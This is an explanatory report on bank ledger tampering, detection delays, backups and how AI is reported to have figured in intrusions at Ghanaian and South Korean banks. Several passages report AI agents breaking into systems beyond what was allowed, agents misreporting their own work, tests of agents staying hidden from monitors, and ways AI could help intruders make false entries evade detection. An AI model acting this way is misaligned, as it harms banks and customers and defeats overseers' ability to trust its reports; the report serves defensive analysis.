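Mandiant's clock also differs from the detection delay. It starts when the intruder gets in, which may be months before the first false entry, and stops when someone finds the intruder. Suppose an intruder enters the toy bank on 1 March, moves 100 from Ana to Cy on 20 March, and is found on 25 March. Mandiant would count 24 days. If the investigators spot the transfer the same day, the detection delay is only five days. If they remove the intruder but miss the transfer, the delay continues until Ana complains, even though Mandiant's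 count stopped on 25 March.

The most direct figures on damaged backups come from Sophos, a security company that surveys managers about ransomware each year. In the 2024 edition, 90% of the financial firms hit by ransomware said that the attackers tried to compromise their backups. The attackers succeeded in 48% of those attempts, which implies that they compromised backups in about 43% of the attacks.

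That is high enough to show that banks can't rely on backups their ordinary administrators can reach. It is much weaker evidence about vaults, because the survey does not separate isolated copies from those on the same network. Sophos sells products that protect against these attacks, and the answers depend on managers' memories. The survey covers ransomware, whose victims know something is wrong, so it does not measure how often backups contain false balances that nobody has noticed.

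### One large bank that cannot pay

A bank that doubts its records could stay closed until it has checked them. The harm from closing depends on the bank's size, because other banks rely on its payments to make their own.

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, first published in 2020, Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used real Fedwire payments to estimate what would happen if one of the five most active US banks could not send any payments for a day. They assumed that the bank could still receive payments and that other banks, not knowing the extent of the problem, kept paying it as usual.

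The money then piles up at the bank that cannot pay. In a toy system of three banks, each starts with 100 at the central bank and pays the other two 40 each per day. Bank A stops sending:

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End of day one | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| End of day two | 260 | 20 | 20 |
| End of day three, if B and C pay everything due | 340 | −20 | −20 |

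Banks B and C are healthy and have sound records, but both run out of money on the third day. Real payments are much less even, so some banks would run short on the first day.

The economists counted a bank as impaired if the missing payments pushed its reserves far below their usual level. On average, the loss of one of the top five banks impaired 38% of the network, measured by assets and excluding the attacked bank. When they assumed that other banks noticed and held on to their money as a precaution, the payments not made totaled more than two and a half times the country's daily GDP. They also found that an interruption starting at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could impair a significant share of the system, and that a supplier shared by many small banks could cause such an interruption.

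These are strong arguments for recovering on the same day, but they depend on the model's assumptions. Other banks would probably learn of a big bank's outage within hours and could stop paying it, which would keep money from piling up there but delay more payments. The Fed could lend to the banks that ran short, as it lent to the Bank of New York in 1985. An impaired bank in the model has lower reserves than usual, which is less serious than failing. The 38% is best read as the share of the system that would need to find money quickly.

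### Reopening early or checking first

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expects the financial system as a whole to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in severe but plausible scenarios (*Financial Stability in Focus*, 2024). This allows more time than the two-hour goal for payment systems and clearing houses, but a long reconciliation would still cause the system to miss the deadline.

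The committee acknowledged from the start that meeting the end-of-day payment deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it. Breeden and Mackinnon report that the 2022 test reinforced this view. In March 2023 the committee amended its standard to allow for such cases, and for cases in which a bank cannot recover until an outside system does. When payment is neither possible nor desirable by the end of the day, firms should have planned ways to limit the damage until service returns.

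The choice turns on how much money could leave for good if the records are false, and how quickly checking reduces the chance that they are. Take a payment system that has restored its data by 2 p.m., and suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that the data contains serious false entries. Four hours of checking cut this to 5% and cost other banks 10 million in delays. Checking overnight cuts it to 1% but misses the end of the day, which costs 60 million. The expected cost of each choice, in millions, is the cost of the delay plus the chance of false data multiplied by the loss:

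| Loss if the data is false | Reopen at 2 p.m. | Check until 6 p.m. | Check overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 12.5 | 60.5 |
| 500 | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 110 | 80 |

With these numbers, reopening at once is cheapest if the possible loss is below about 67 million. Checking until the evening is best from there up to 1,250 million, and missing the deadline is best above that. A bank under attack will not know any of these figures accurately, but it can estimate some beforehand, such as the largest sum that could leave in an afternoon and the time a full reconciliation takes.

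The table also shows why limited reopening is attractive. If the system accepts only urgent payments that both sides have confirmed by another route, its maximum loss may fall from 2,000 million to 50 million, and it can start at 2 p.m. without a large risk. Holding back the other payments still causes delays, so the saving is smaller than the table implies. Mackinnon and Benjamin encourage firms to work out in advance which transactions they would process first and whether they have the data to identify them. Some of their participants had not tested all the workarounds they might use.

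The decision on when to reopen also depends on other people's confidence. A system that reopens in the afternoon, finds a false entry and closes again may be harder to trust than one that stayed shut until morning. But Mackinnon and Benjamin warn that in a long outage, market participants may stop trading because they doubt that their trades will ever settle. They suggest that firms should be able to judge when a deliberate pause has itself become a threat. Probably the most practical lesson from the tests is Danmarks Nationalbank's finding that agreeing and testing principles for reopening beforehand makes these decisions quicker and better founded.

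### Paying while the systems are down

A bank could more easily stay closed to check its records if people had another way to pay. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, reports a survey of 25 central banks that OMFIF, a central banking think tank, published with the company Giesecke+Devrient on 1 December 2026. If the biggest payment provider in their country went down for a day, more than 70% would see a critical or significant danger to the stability of the financial system. But 92% reported that digital payments that work without a connection, known as offline payments, were either missing or came only in limited or proprietary versions.

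The 92% represents 23 of the 25 central banks that responded. The survey also reports that 71% named offline payments among the issues most in need of public intervention. No whole number of banks out of 25 gives 71%, so at least one presumably skipped that question. Giesecke+Devrient prints banknotes and sells offline payment technology, which gives it an interest in the result. The main finding is still believable, because Federal Reserve staff reported in 2024 that they had found no fully offline digital payment system in use. Some services sold as offline can record a purchase without a connection but need one later to move the money.

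That later step matters for rebuilding accounts. Suppose the toy bank closes for two days to check its ledger, and Ana pays Ben 20 by tapping her phone against his. Both phones keep a record, so this internal transfer, unlike most, leaves evidence outside the bank's own systems. But the bank cannot check Ana's balance when she pays, and if she has found a way to spend the same 20 twice, it finds out only when the records arrive. A low cap on offline payments would limit the loss, as the cap on card spending did for Hilltop.

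Until such systems exist, the fallback is mostly cash, which people can withdraw and then spend without a connection or any change to the ledger. But cash is hard to distribute when the bank doesn't know its customers' balances. To give each of its three customers 50 during the closure, the toy bank would need 150, but it has only 100 in its cash machines. It would have to get more notes from the central bank or give each customer about 30.

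## Bank intrusions in which AI is reported to have played a part

No public case shows anyone using AI to falsify a bank's ledger. In the attacks on financial firms that officials or investigators have linked to AI, the intruders copied personal data, stole money or disrupted payments. Most of the recent claims concern AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries out the steps itself. The evidence that agents took part is strong for the attacks in South Korea but weak for those in Ghana, which did more harm to everyday banking.

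### Ghana's payment outages

On Friday 27 November 2026, customers of several Ghanaian banks could not use their banking apps or move money. Four banks blamed system maintenance and a fifth reported technical difficulties, according to *Ghanaian banks face service outages amid cyberattack investigations* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. At a bankers' dinner the next day, the governor of the Bank of Ghana, the central bank, spoke of "agent swarm" attacks, meaning attacks by many AI agents working in parallel.

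The Bank of Ghana confirmed that cyberattacks had hit several sectors, including finance. It said there "is nothing to suggest that customers' deposits have been compromised" (Greig, 2026, *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions*). It also cut the daily limits on bank accounts and on mobile money wallets, which are accounts people use from their phones. Banks had to extend their hours to serve customers who needed to move more than the new limits allowed.

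On Monday 30 November Ghana's president ordered a task force chaired by the country's Cyber Security Authority to investigate. The same day GhIPSS, which runs payments between the country's banks, suspended online banking platforms as a precaution. Two days later, instant transfers between banks and transfers to mobile wallets were still badly disrupted. Those two channels normally carry about GH¢91 billion ($7.7 billion) a month, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026).

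On Thursday 3 December the communications minister, Sam George, told Parliament that all but eight of the traditional commercial banks had resumed online banking, and that he expected the other eight to follow by the end of the day. He also said that the authorities were holding six people and that nobody had compromised the systems of the central bank or GhIPSS (Mensah 2026, *Most Ghanaian banks have restored online services after cyberattacks*).

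Two days later, a spokesman for the Cyber Security Authority said that "from what we know now" the attackers had aimed at payment service providers, which pass payments between banks, shops and apps, and not at individual depositors (Mensah 2026, *Cyberattacks*). By Monday 7 December the task force's seven-day deadline had expired and it was still finishing its work. Officials expected it to brief the president that day (Mensah 2026, *Mahama to receive cyberattack probe update after seven-day deadline*).

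### What happened to the Ghanaian ledgers

Banks caused much of the outage deliberately. *Don't panic, cyber attacks on banks are under control* (Mensah, 2026) reports that the Cyber Security Authority had advised banks to take precautions, which in most cases meant suspending their digital platforms while they fixed them. The length of the outage is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the attackers did.

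Abubakar Issaka, who heads an association of Ghanaian security experts, said the attacks began on Thursday 26 November and called the banks' recovery by the following Tuesday "not impressive". He blamed banks for failing to rehearse their response (Mensah, *Banks' slow recovery from cyberattacks exposes failure to test incident response plans*, 2026). He may be right, but a bank that had fixed its own systems still had to meet new security requirements before going back online, so even a bank with an excellent recovery plan could have been offline that Tuesday.

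The central bank's statement about deposits is reassuring but limited. It came two days after the first outages, while the investigation continued, and the agencies did not answer Greig's question about whether anyone had stolen money. To give a firmer assurance, a bank would have to reconcile its ledger line by line with the records of GhIPSS and the mobile money companies. By 7 December neither the central bank nor the task force had announced the results of any such check.

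The official response suggests the authorities feared that someone was sending false payment orders through a payment service provider's connection, as thieves did at C&M Software in Brazil without altering customers' balances. The new security requirements dealt particularly with requests that reach banks from these providers. Lower transaction limits reduce how much money can leave, and the governor told banks to report unauthorised transfers to a team on duty around the clock. But no Ghanaian authority has published details that would confirm this kind of attack.

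Suspending a payment system also creates some repair work. Suppose Ana moves 50 from the toy bank to her phone wallet. The bank lowers her balance from 500 to 450, but the suspension starts before the wallet company credits her, so she is missing 50. Staff can settle this fairly easily from GhIPSS's record of the payment.

The number of such cases was probably manageable. GhIPSS's instant system averaged 19.4 million transfers a month in 2026, or about 7.5 a second. If the suspension interrupted ten seconds' worth of payments, it left about 75 transfers to trace across the country. An uncontrolled crash could leave far more, since nobody would have time to let the queue empty.

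### How the "agent swarm" became a fact

The governor's remark is the main public evidence that AI was involved in Ghana, and the central bank did not confirm it in its own statement. On 1 December The New Statesman, in *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026), noted this but found AI involvement plausible because several services had gone down within 48 hours. A local security practitioner told the paper he could not rule out a link to ARTEX, the AI tool investigators had found in the South Korean attacks, but this is not evidence of a link.

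Five days later, The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026) presented the swarm as fact and described AI tools probing "hundreds of weak points at machine speed", although the task force had published nothing in the meantime.

The 48-hour timeframe is also weak evidence of a swarm. Banks that use the same payment provider can all lose a service when that provider fails, whether the attacker is a swarm or one person. Some platforms went down because their owners switched them off. Better evidence may exist, because the minister told Parliament on 1 December that the authorities knew who was behind the attacks and how they had done it. But on 5 December officials still described the six detainees as people of interest.

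### South Korea's loan-agent websites

The South Korean intrusions came to light on 30 September 2026. On 5 October the count was seven financial firms and more than 67,000 people, according to Park's *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). By 14 October it was 16 firms and about 100,000 records, according to Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). The victims included four banks, four savings banks, consumer lenders and cryptocurrency businesses.

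Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people, and Shinhan Bank reported one affecting 25,000. KB Kookmin Bank counted 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

The intruder entered one bank through a service that lets loan brokers check the progress of applications, and another through a system that supports employees working on their phones (Coker 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee 2026) quotes Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security, who compared this to climbing in through a window. He said the attacker had reached the banks' supporting networks, which have weaker security, but not their core networks.

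Investigators mostly blamed ordinary neglect. The Financial Services Commission, the regulator, found failings at 130 of the 555 firms it had reviewed by 8 October. Common failings were missing security updates, old systems that their makers no longer supported, a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, and weak login and permission checks on systems that outsiders can reach. Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, describes the apparent failures as ordinary cyber hygiene, "the kind U.S. regulators keep naming". An AI agent may find an unpatched system sooner than a person would, but installing the patch protects against both.

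Everything published about these attacks concerns copied data. By 14 October, regulators had found no evidence that the intruder had obtained account or card numbers. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) repeats an earlier report from the news site BleepingComputer that the attacks exposed credit card information and caused some outages. The regulators' account deserves more weight because it is later and they could question the firms directly, though the firms were still checking their systems.

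Nobody has reported that the intruder changed anything, so the banks had no ledger to restore. They recovered by closing the way in, finding out whose data had been taken and warning customers about scams. A changed loan limit would be hard to detect, however. If someone raised Ben's overdraft limit at the toy bank from 100 to 1,000, no balance would change and nothing would fail to reconcile until Ben borrowed the money. To find the change, the bank would have to compare its list of limits with an older copy, so banks have a reason to keep such lists in a vault along with the balances.

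According to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), the commission's chairman told Parliament that defending against AI requires using AI. The chairman said the government was considering easing the South Korean rules that separate financial firms' internal networks from outside ones, so that firms could use outside AI services. Such services could help firms find their weak points faster, but easing the rules might weaken the protection of the ledgers. The intruder apparently never reached the core networks, and separation may be part of the reason. A sensible compromise would let outside AI tools examine the supporting networks first and keep the core system cut off.

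### Other attacks on financial firms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to judge how much each could pay. The criminal threatened to publish the data but did not encrypt it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about thirty organisations, including financial institutions, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The purpose was espionage, and Anthropic did not report any altered accounts.

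North Korean thieves have taken the largest sums. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells protection against such attacks, reported in May that North Korean groups had stolen billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025 with the help of "AI-powered deception", such as the use of AI to create a false identity. The public record of transactions accurately shows a stolen cryptocurrency payment, but the rightful owner has still lost the money. Much the same happened to Bangladesh Bank, whose stolen payments were accurately recorded in the New York Fed's ledger.

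In other incidents, the AI agents belonged to a laboratory and no criminal was directing them. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes two such incidents. Agents from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into a database of Australia's public health insurer, Medicare, and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither organization is a bank, and there are no reports of altered financial records in either case.

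The Medicare case is still relevant to detection delay because OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach several weeks afterward, in a message to a general public email address. If an agent had changed the toy bank's ledger and the bank had found out that late, all 30 of its daily copies might have been contaminated. OpenAI has since changed its procedures to notify victims quickly, and cited a more recent case in which it did so within 48 hours.

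### Proving that an attacker used AI

Officials and journalists have relied on four kinds of evidence for AI involvement:

| Evidence | Where it appeared | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The speed and breadth of the attack | Ghana, early reports from South Korea | That automation is likely |
| Traces of an AI tool at the victim | South Korea | Which tool, but not who used it |
| Files on the attacker's own servers | South Korea | What the attacker asked the AI to do |
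| The AI company's own logs | Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases | What its own models did |

Some experts concluded from the speed of the attacks that AI was involved. Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, told Lee that its use was "highly likely" because people would have needed weeks or months for attacks on that scale. But criminals have used automatic scanners for decades, and those also probe many firms at once. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of bank intrusions involve AI agents, and that 60% of those hit many firms within days, compared with 20% of the others. Seeing a fast, broad attack would then raise the chance that agents were involved from 30% to 56%, so investigators would need more evidence than speed.

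CrowdStrike linked all the attacks it examined in South Korea to one internet address. According to Coker, that address hosted a copy of ARTEX, an openly available tool that uses AI to test systems for weaknesses, along with instructions in Chinese for a language model. A second server held histories of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's program for working with AI agents, and the files listed targets that overlapped with the known victims. In one session, the attacker asked for help finding groups on the messaging app Telegram that might buy the stolen data.

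Those files are good evidence that AI was used, but much weaker evidence of who was responsible. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. In one session the user asked for help with a CV and gave a birth date that made the person 19, but then gave the person's age as 26. Police said most of the 28 internet addresses they had identified served to hide the attacker's real location. The use of ARTEX doesn't identify the attacker, because anyone can use it. Later in October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a separate group that also used it.

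Attackers are hard to identify even when they don't use AI. South Korean financial firms have reported 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, and investigators have identified the attackers in two, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). The article names ransomware gangs in two of the cases, and such gangs usually identify themselves to get paid.

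An AI company's logs are the most direct evidence that an attacker used AI, but they cover only that company's models. The attacker in South Korea used models from several companies, and CrowdStrike thought a reseller had probably supplied access to one of them. No single company would have seen the whole operation. Without logs or captured files, observers can only guess, as one did after the Hilltop National Bank outage in Wyoming.

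A case of AI falsifying a ledger is easy to miss, because the bank would first have to discover the false entries, and then someone would have to find evidence of how the intruder made them. If AI agents had falsified records at 20 banks, half the banks had noticed, and investigators had obtained the attacker's files in a fifth of those cases, the public record would contain two examples.

If an agent did alter a ledger, its session history might supply most of the list of false transactions that the repair tools need. The bank would have to check each item against its own log, because agents can misreport their work. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work. Investigators also can't count on getting the history. CrowdStrike could read the South Korean files because the attacker had left the folders open to the internet.

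## Does AI make tampering harder to detect in time?

AI has made it cheaper to break into computer networks, and several published tests measure how good models have become at it. They provide much less evidence about how long a bank would take to notice false entries, and that delay determines whether the bank still has a clean copy of its ledger. A bank may discover an attack when security staff spot unusual activity on the network, when a card network's file doesn't match the ledger, or when a customer notices a wrong balance.

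### Tests of breaking in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to find its own way through. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. It also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

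Models have improved quickly. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the test, reports that on a fixed budget of ten million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), the average rose from 1.7 steps for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that later in 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32 steps in six of ten attempts. AISI estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its previous estimate was eight months.

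Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines how much of that account the public evidence supports. It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure whether a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

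Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Software makers reported a much larger number of serious flaws after its release, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use to search for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

AISI describes the networks it simulated as small and weakly defended. They seem reasonably similar to the neglected loan-broker websites through which the intruder entered South Korean banks, but not to a well-run core banking system.

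None of Epoch AI's benchmarks measures whether a model can falsify accounting records. One tests defence by having a model write rules to detect known kinds of attack in a company's logs. The closest to bank records uses 405 programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain, all of which thieves had exploited. Mythos Preview exploited every program Anthropic tested it on. But the blockchain publicly and accurately records such thefts, so this benchmark tests whether a model can steal money, not whether it can hide the loss.

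### Tests of staying hidden

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and models lost no points for setting off security alerts, so a model could have set one off at each of the 32 steps and still got full marks.

*StealthBench* (2026) tests what AISI left out. It ran eight agent models through 14 simulated tasks and used a panel of three other models to judge whether each agent had done anything that would give it away. It also collected incidents from real security-research agents, which were verified by hand. The agents regularly gave themselves away, even when instructed not to. The judges agreed fairly well about careless handling of passwords but less well about how much activity was too conspicuous, so the overall failure rates are less certain than the individual incidents.

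A real incident also suggests this. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through an anonymity network, and the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. But AISI knew that an AI agent was using the system and had staff on hand who understood it. A bank would have to pick out the same signal from the traffic of thousands of employees, possibly on a Saturday night.

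In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey (2026) similarly told a parliamentary committee on 9 July that the most advanced models still struggled to work "reliably, persistently and covertly" in demanding real conditions, but that nobody could assume this would last. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held, the tasks that models could complete roughly doubled in length between his letter and early December. Completing longer tasks does not necessarily make a model better at working covertly, but I would not rely on a limit observed in July.

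Even if an intruder leaves no trace on the network, the false entry stays in the ledger. How soon the bank finds it depends largely on who else has a record of the same money. There seems to be no published test of how AI affects this delay. To measure the effect, researchers would have to plant false entries in a copy of a bank's ledger, some made by people and some by AI agents, and count the days until the bank's ordinary checks found them.

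### Using machine learning to find false entries

Research on detection comes mostly from auditing. Annual audits must include journal entry tests, rules that flag entries for review, such as large sums posted at midnight. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, explain that these rules look for known patterns and often produce very long lists of entries, most of which an auditor has to clear by hand.

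*Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017) also looked for unfamiliar patterns. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each entry into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the entry from them. After training on a company's books, it rebuilds common kinds of entry accurately and rare ones badly, so the size of the error measures how unusual an entry is. It needs no examples of fraud, which is a large advantage because companies have few confirmed cases to train on. *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) calls methods that work without labelled examples essential for that reason.

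The 2017 researchers inserted two kinds of false entries into real companies' books. Some contained a rare value, such as a rarely used account. Others combined ordinary values in an unusual way, as if someone had charged rent to the travel account. The second kind is more like an entry that someone has made to look normal.

The network's reported F1 scores were about 33 on one company's data and 17 on another's, and it beat the older methods it was compared with. An F1 score combines the share of false entries a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. If the network caught every planted entry, about one in five of its alerts was correct at a score of 33, and about one in eleven at 17.

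Those figures are old, but false alarms are still the main difficulty. Gronewald and colleagues are combining the auditors' rules with machine learning to shorten the lists, and so far have tested this on synthetic data. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) evaluates detectors under a limit on how many entries people have time to check. It also describes a synthetic ledger with eight kinds of planted anomaly, six of them placed among entries that the auditors' rules would already pick out. A detector therefore has to distinguish false entries from honest ones that look just as risky.

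The number of flagged entries that staff can check matters even more at a bank. Suppose a bank posts ten million entries a day, one of which is false, and its detector flags 99% of false entries and one in a thousand honest ones. The detector would flag about 10,000 entries a day. If staff had time to check 200 of them, chosen at random, they would have about a 2% chance of checking the false one. If the detector made a tenth as many false alarms, the chance would be about 20%.

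Ranking the list by suspicion would help little if the false entry looked ordinary. For example, an entry that moves 100 from Ana to Cy, who have paid each other before, has ordinary values in an ordinary combination, so the detector has little basis for ranking it near the top. These methods are better suited to company ledgers, where each account has a purpose that an entry may not fit.

AI might do more good by helping staff with reconciliation, where the evidence comes from outside the bank. A model could read payment messages and suggest why each break arose, leaving staff more time for the difficult ones. Independent error rates are hard to find for such tools, as they are for AI tools that scan backups for corruption. Error rates matter because a tool can give an innocent explanation for a break caused by theft. A tool that closes 2,000 breaks a day with 99.5% accuracy closes ten of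 them wrongly. A sensible bank would let the tool suggest explanations but require it to cite a matching outside record before closing a break.

### Official warnings

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued its strongest statement on AI on 25 June 2026. Its General Board had just raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe", according to *ESRB*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

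The Board's reasoning in ESRB's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is mainly about time. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a known flaw into a working attack, but the Board says models now do it in minutes or hours. Software makers often have 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer makes it public, and banks then test the fix before installing it. With many more flaws to fix, a bank may have to choose between leaving a flaw unfixed and installing a fix it hasn't tested properly.

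The Board expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short to medium term. It expects the benefits to defenders to arrive gradually over the next few years, partly because banks, unlike criminals, must follow rules on testing and uptime. The warning covers flaws, fixes and shared suppliers. It does not discuss ledgers, backups or how a bank would find a false balance.

A companion report, ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), comes closer to the problem of contaminated backups. In one of its three invented scenarios, foreign intelligence services use AI to gain a lasting presence in most large EU banks within three months. The banks notice anomalies but generally put them down to system noise. The spies only copy information, but they are inside for longer than the toy bank keeps its daily copies, so if they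 had altered accounts instead, they could have contaminated all of those copies. ESRB gives the scenario no probability and intends it for discussion.

Other authorities have dealt with backups more directly:

- The ECB wrote to the heads of the banks it supervises on 7 July. Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, asked for an action plan by 31 October and listed regularly tested backup and restoration among the longer-term measures. She also postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February to free up staff.
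- The European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the regulation of banking, insurance and markets in the EU, followed on 31 July. In ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), they suggest making sure that backups "are not exposed to the same risks as primary systems" and replacing periodic monitoring with continuous monitoring. These are examples, and they add no new requirements.
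- In Britain, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement in May. They judged that current models exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and advised firms to consider AI-enabled defences. Their paragraph on recovery is two sentences long.
- A British group of firms and authorities said that the time taken to fix flaws might have to fall from weeks to days, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

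The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that banks extend fast, automatic software fixes to their backup systems, which would close security holes there sooner. But if a faulty fix reaches the live system and the backup on the same night, the bank could lose both. Updating the backup a few days later would be safer, provided its connections are closed in the meantime.

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across 24 countries and jurisdictions. In August he wrote to the G20's finance ministers that AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk (FSB, 2026). The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* reports that he asked firms to prepare for disruption at many institutions at once and to be able to restore systems and data from "bare metal", meaning onto empty machines. His July letter had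 already raised bare-metal restoration for Britain's most important services, along with a stand-in facility to provide a minimum level of service.

Rebuilding on empty machines removes the attacker's software but doesn't correct a false balance, which is restored along with the rest of the data. Nor would it repair the data in the worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, which The Record summarises. In that case, an attacker overwrites data across the financial infrastructure, restoration could take years, and people might withdraw their money because they no longer trust their balances. Everyone would notice such a destructive attack on the first day.

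The agreement among these authorities is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely partly on the same small set of tests. ESRB's report reproduces AISI's results on "The Last Ones", and Bailey's letter also cites an AISI evaluation. The Record noted in August that although software makers were issuing more fixes, nobody had yet seen widespread attacks using the newly disclosed flaws.

### How AI could lengthen the detection delay

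An intruder who wants false entries to last has to make them agree with the rest of the books. That takes knowledge of the bank that few criminals have, and the Carbanak gang spent months collecting it. AI models can already do double-entry bookkeeping and read a bank's internal documents quickly, so more intruders might avoid the kind of one-sided change that the toy bank finds at the close.

This could make the average delay much longer even if the bank's checks work as well as before. Suppose that out of ten false entries, eight are one-sided and the bank finds them in a day, while two balance and stay hidden until a customer complains after 45 days. The average delay is 9.8 days. If AI reverses the proportions, so that eight of the ten balance, the average rises to 36.2 days, which is nearly four times as long and exceeds the toy bank's 30-day retention period.

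AI could also help intruders reach the backups. Attackers compromised backups in about 43% of the ransomware attacks on financial firms in the Sophos survey, mostly before the current models existed. Backup software has flaws like any other software, and a bank under pressure to fix hundreds of flaws a month will probably fix its internet-facing systems first.

Several banks might also be attacked at once, when each needs the others' records. Many banks run on the same few core systems, so one flaw could plausibly cause this. Suppose the toy bank loses a day of entries and, for some incoming payments, only the sending bank knows which customer the money was for. If the toy bank is the only victim, it can ask the sending banks. If the same attack has damaged the banks that sent 30% of those payments, that 30% of the money goes into the suspense account and stays there until they recover. The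 clearing house's files would reduce that share. Specialists who could help would also be busy at the other banks.

More attacks would also mean more failures, even if detection took no longer. If a fifth of silent corruption goes undetected for longer than the victim keeps its copies, five cases a year would leave one bank without a clean copy, and fifteen would leave three.

### What a cleverer intruder still cannot change

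An intruder who takes control of the toy bank does not gain control of the central bank's ledger. The statement still shows 900, and the card network still expects to be paid. To make those records agree with a false ledger, the intruder has to break into a second institution, which is probably better defended.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of breaking into the bank and a 1% chance of breaking into the central bank. The chance of breaking into both is 0.2%. If AI doubles each chance, the chance of both rises to 0.8%, which is four times as high but still below 1%. The calculation treats the two break-ins as unrelated, so it understates the risk if both institutions run the same flawed software. It also doesn't apply to internal transfers, because there is no second institution to break into.

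A faster attack can also help the bank. After a slow attack like Carbanak's, months of full backups are suspect. If an AI agent makes its first false entry three days after breaking in, a backup that is a week old at that point contains neither the attacker's software nor any false entries.

An intruder who wants to spoil every copy, on the other hand, has to wait for the old ones to expire, and AI cannot make 30 days pass any faster. The false entries are exposed to discovery throughout. If there is the same chance of discovery each day, these are the chances that nobody notices for a given time:

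| Chance of discovery each day | Unnoticed for 30 days | For 60 days | For 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 21% | 5% | 1% |
| 2.5% | 47% | 22% | 10% |

If AI halves the daily chance of detecting a false entry from 5% to 2.5%, an attacker's chance of outlasting 30 days of copies rises from 21% to 47%. Keeping the copies for 60 days brings it back to 22%, so doubling the retention period roughly offsets the halved chance of detection. This assumes the chance is the same every day. In practice, if Ana didn't look at the false entry in the first month, she is less likely to look at it in the second, so longer retention helps somewhat less.

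Defenders can use the same models as attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents that attacked and defended systems in a competition. The defending agents fixed flaws in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' lead disappeared once the researchers added operational constraints. Banks have many such constraints. For example, a bank can't switch off its payment system to install a fix. The result is over a year old, and both sides now have much stronger models.

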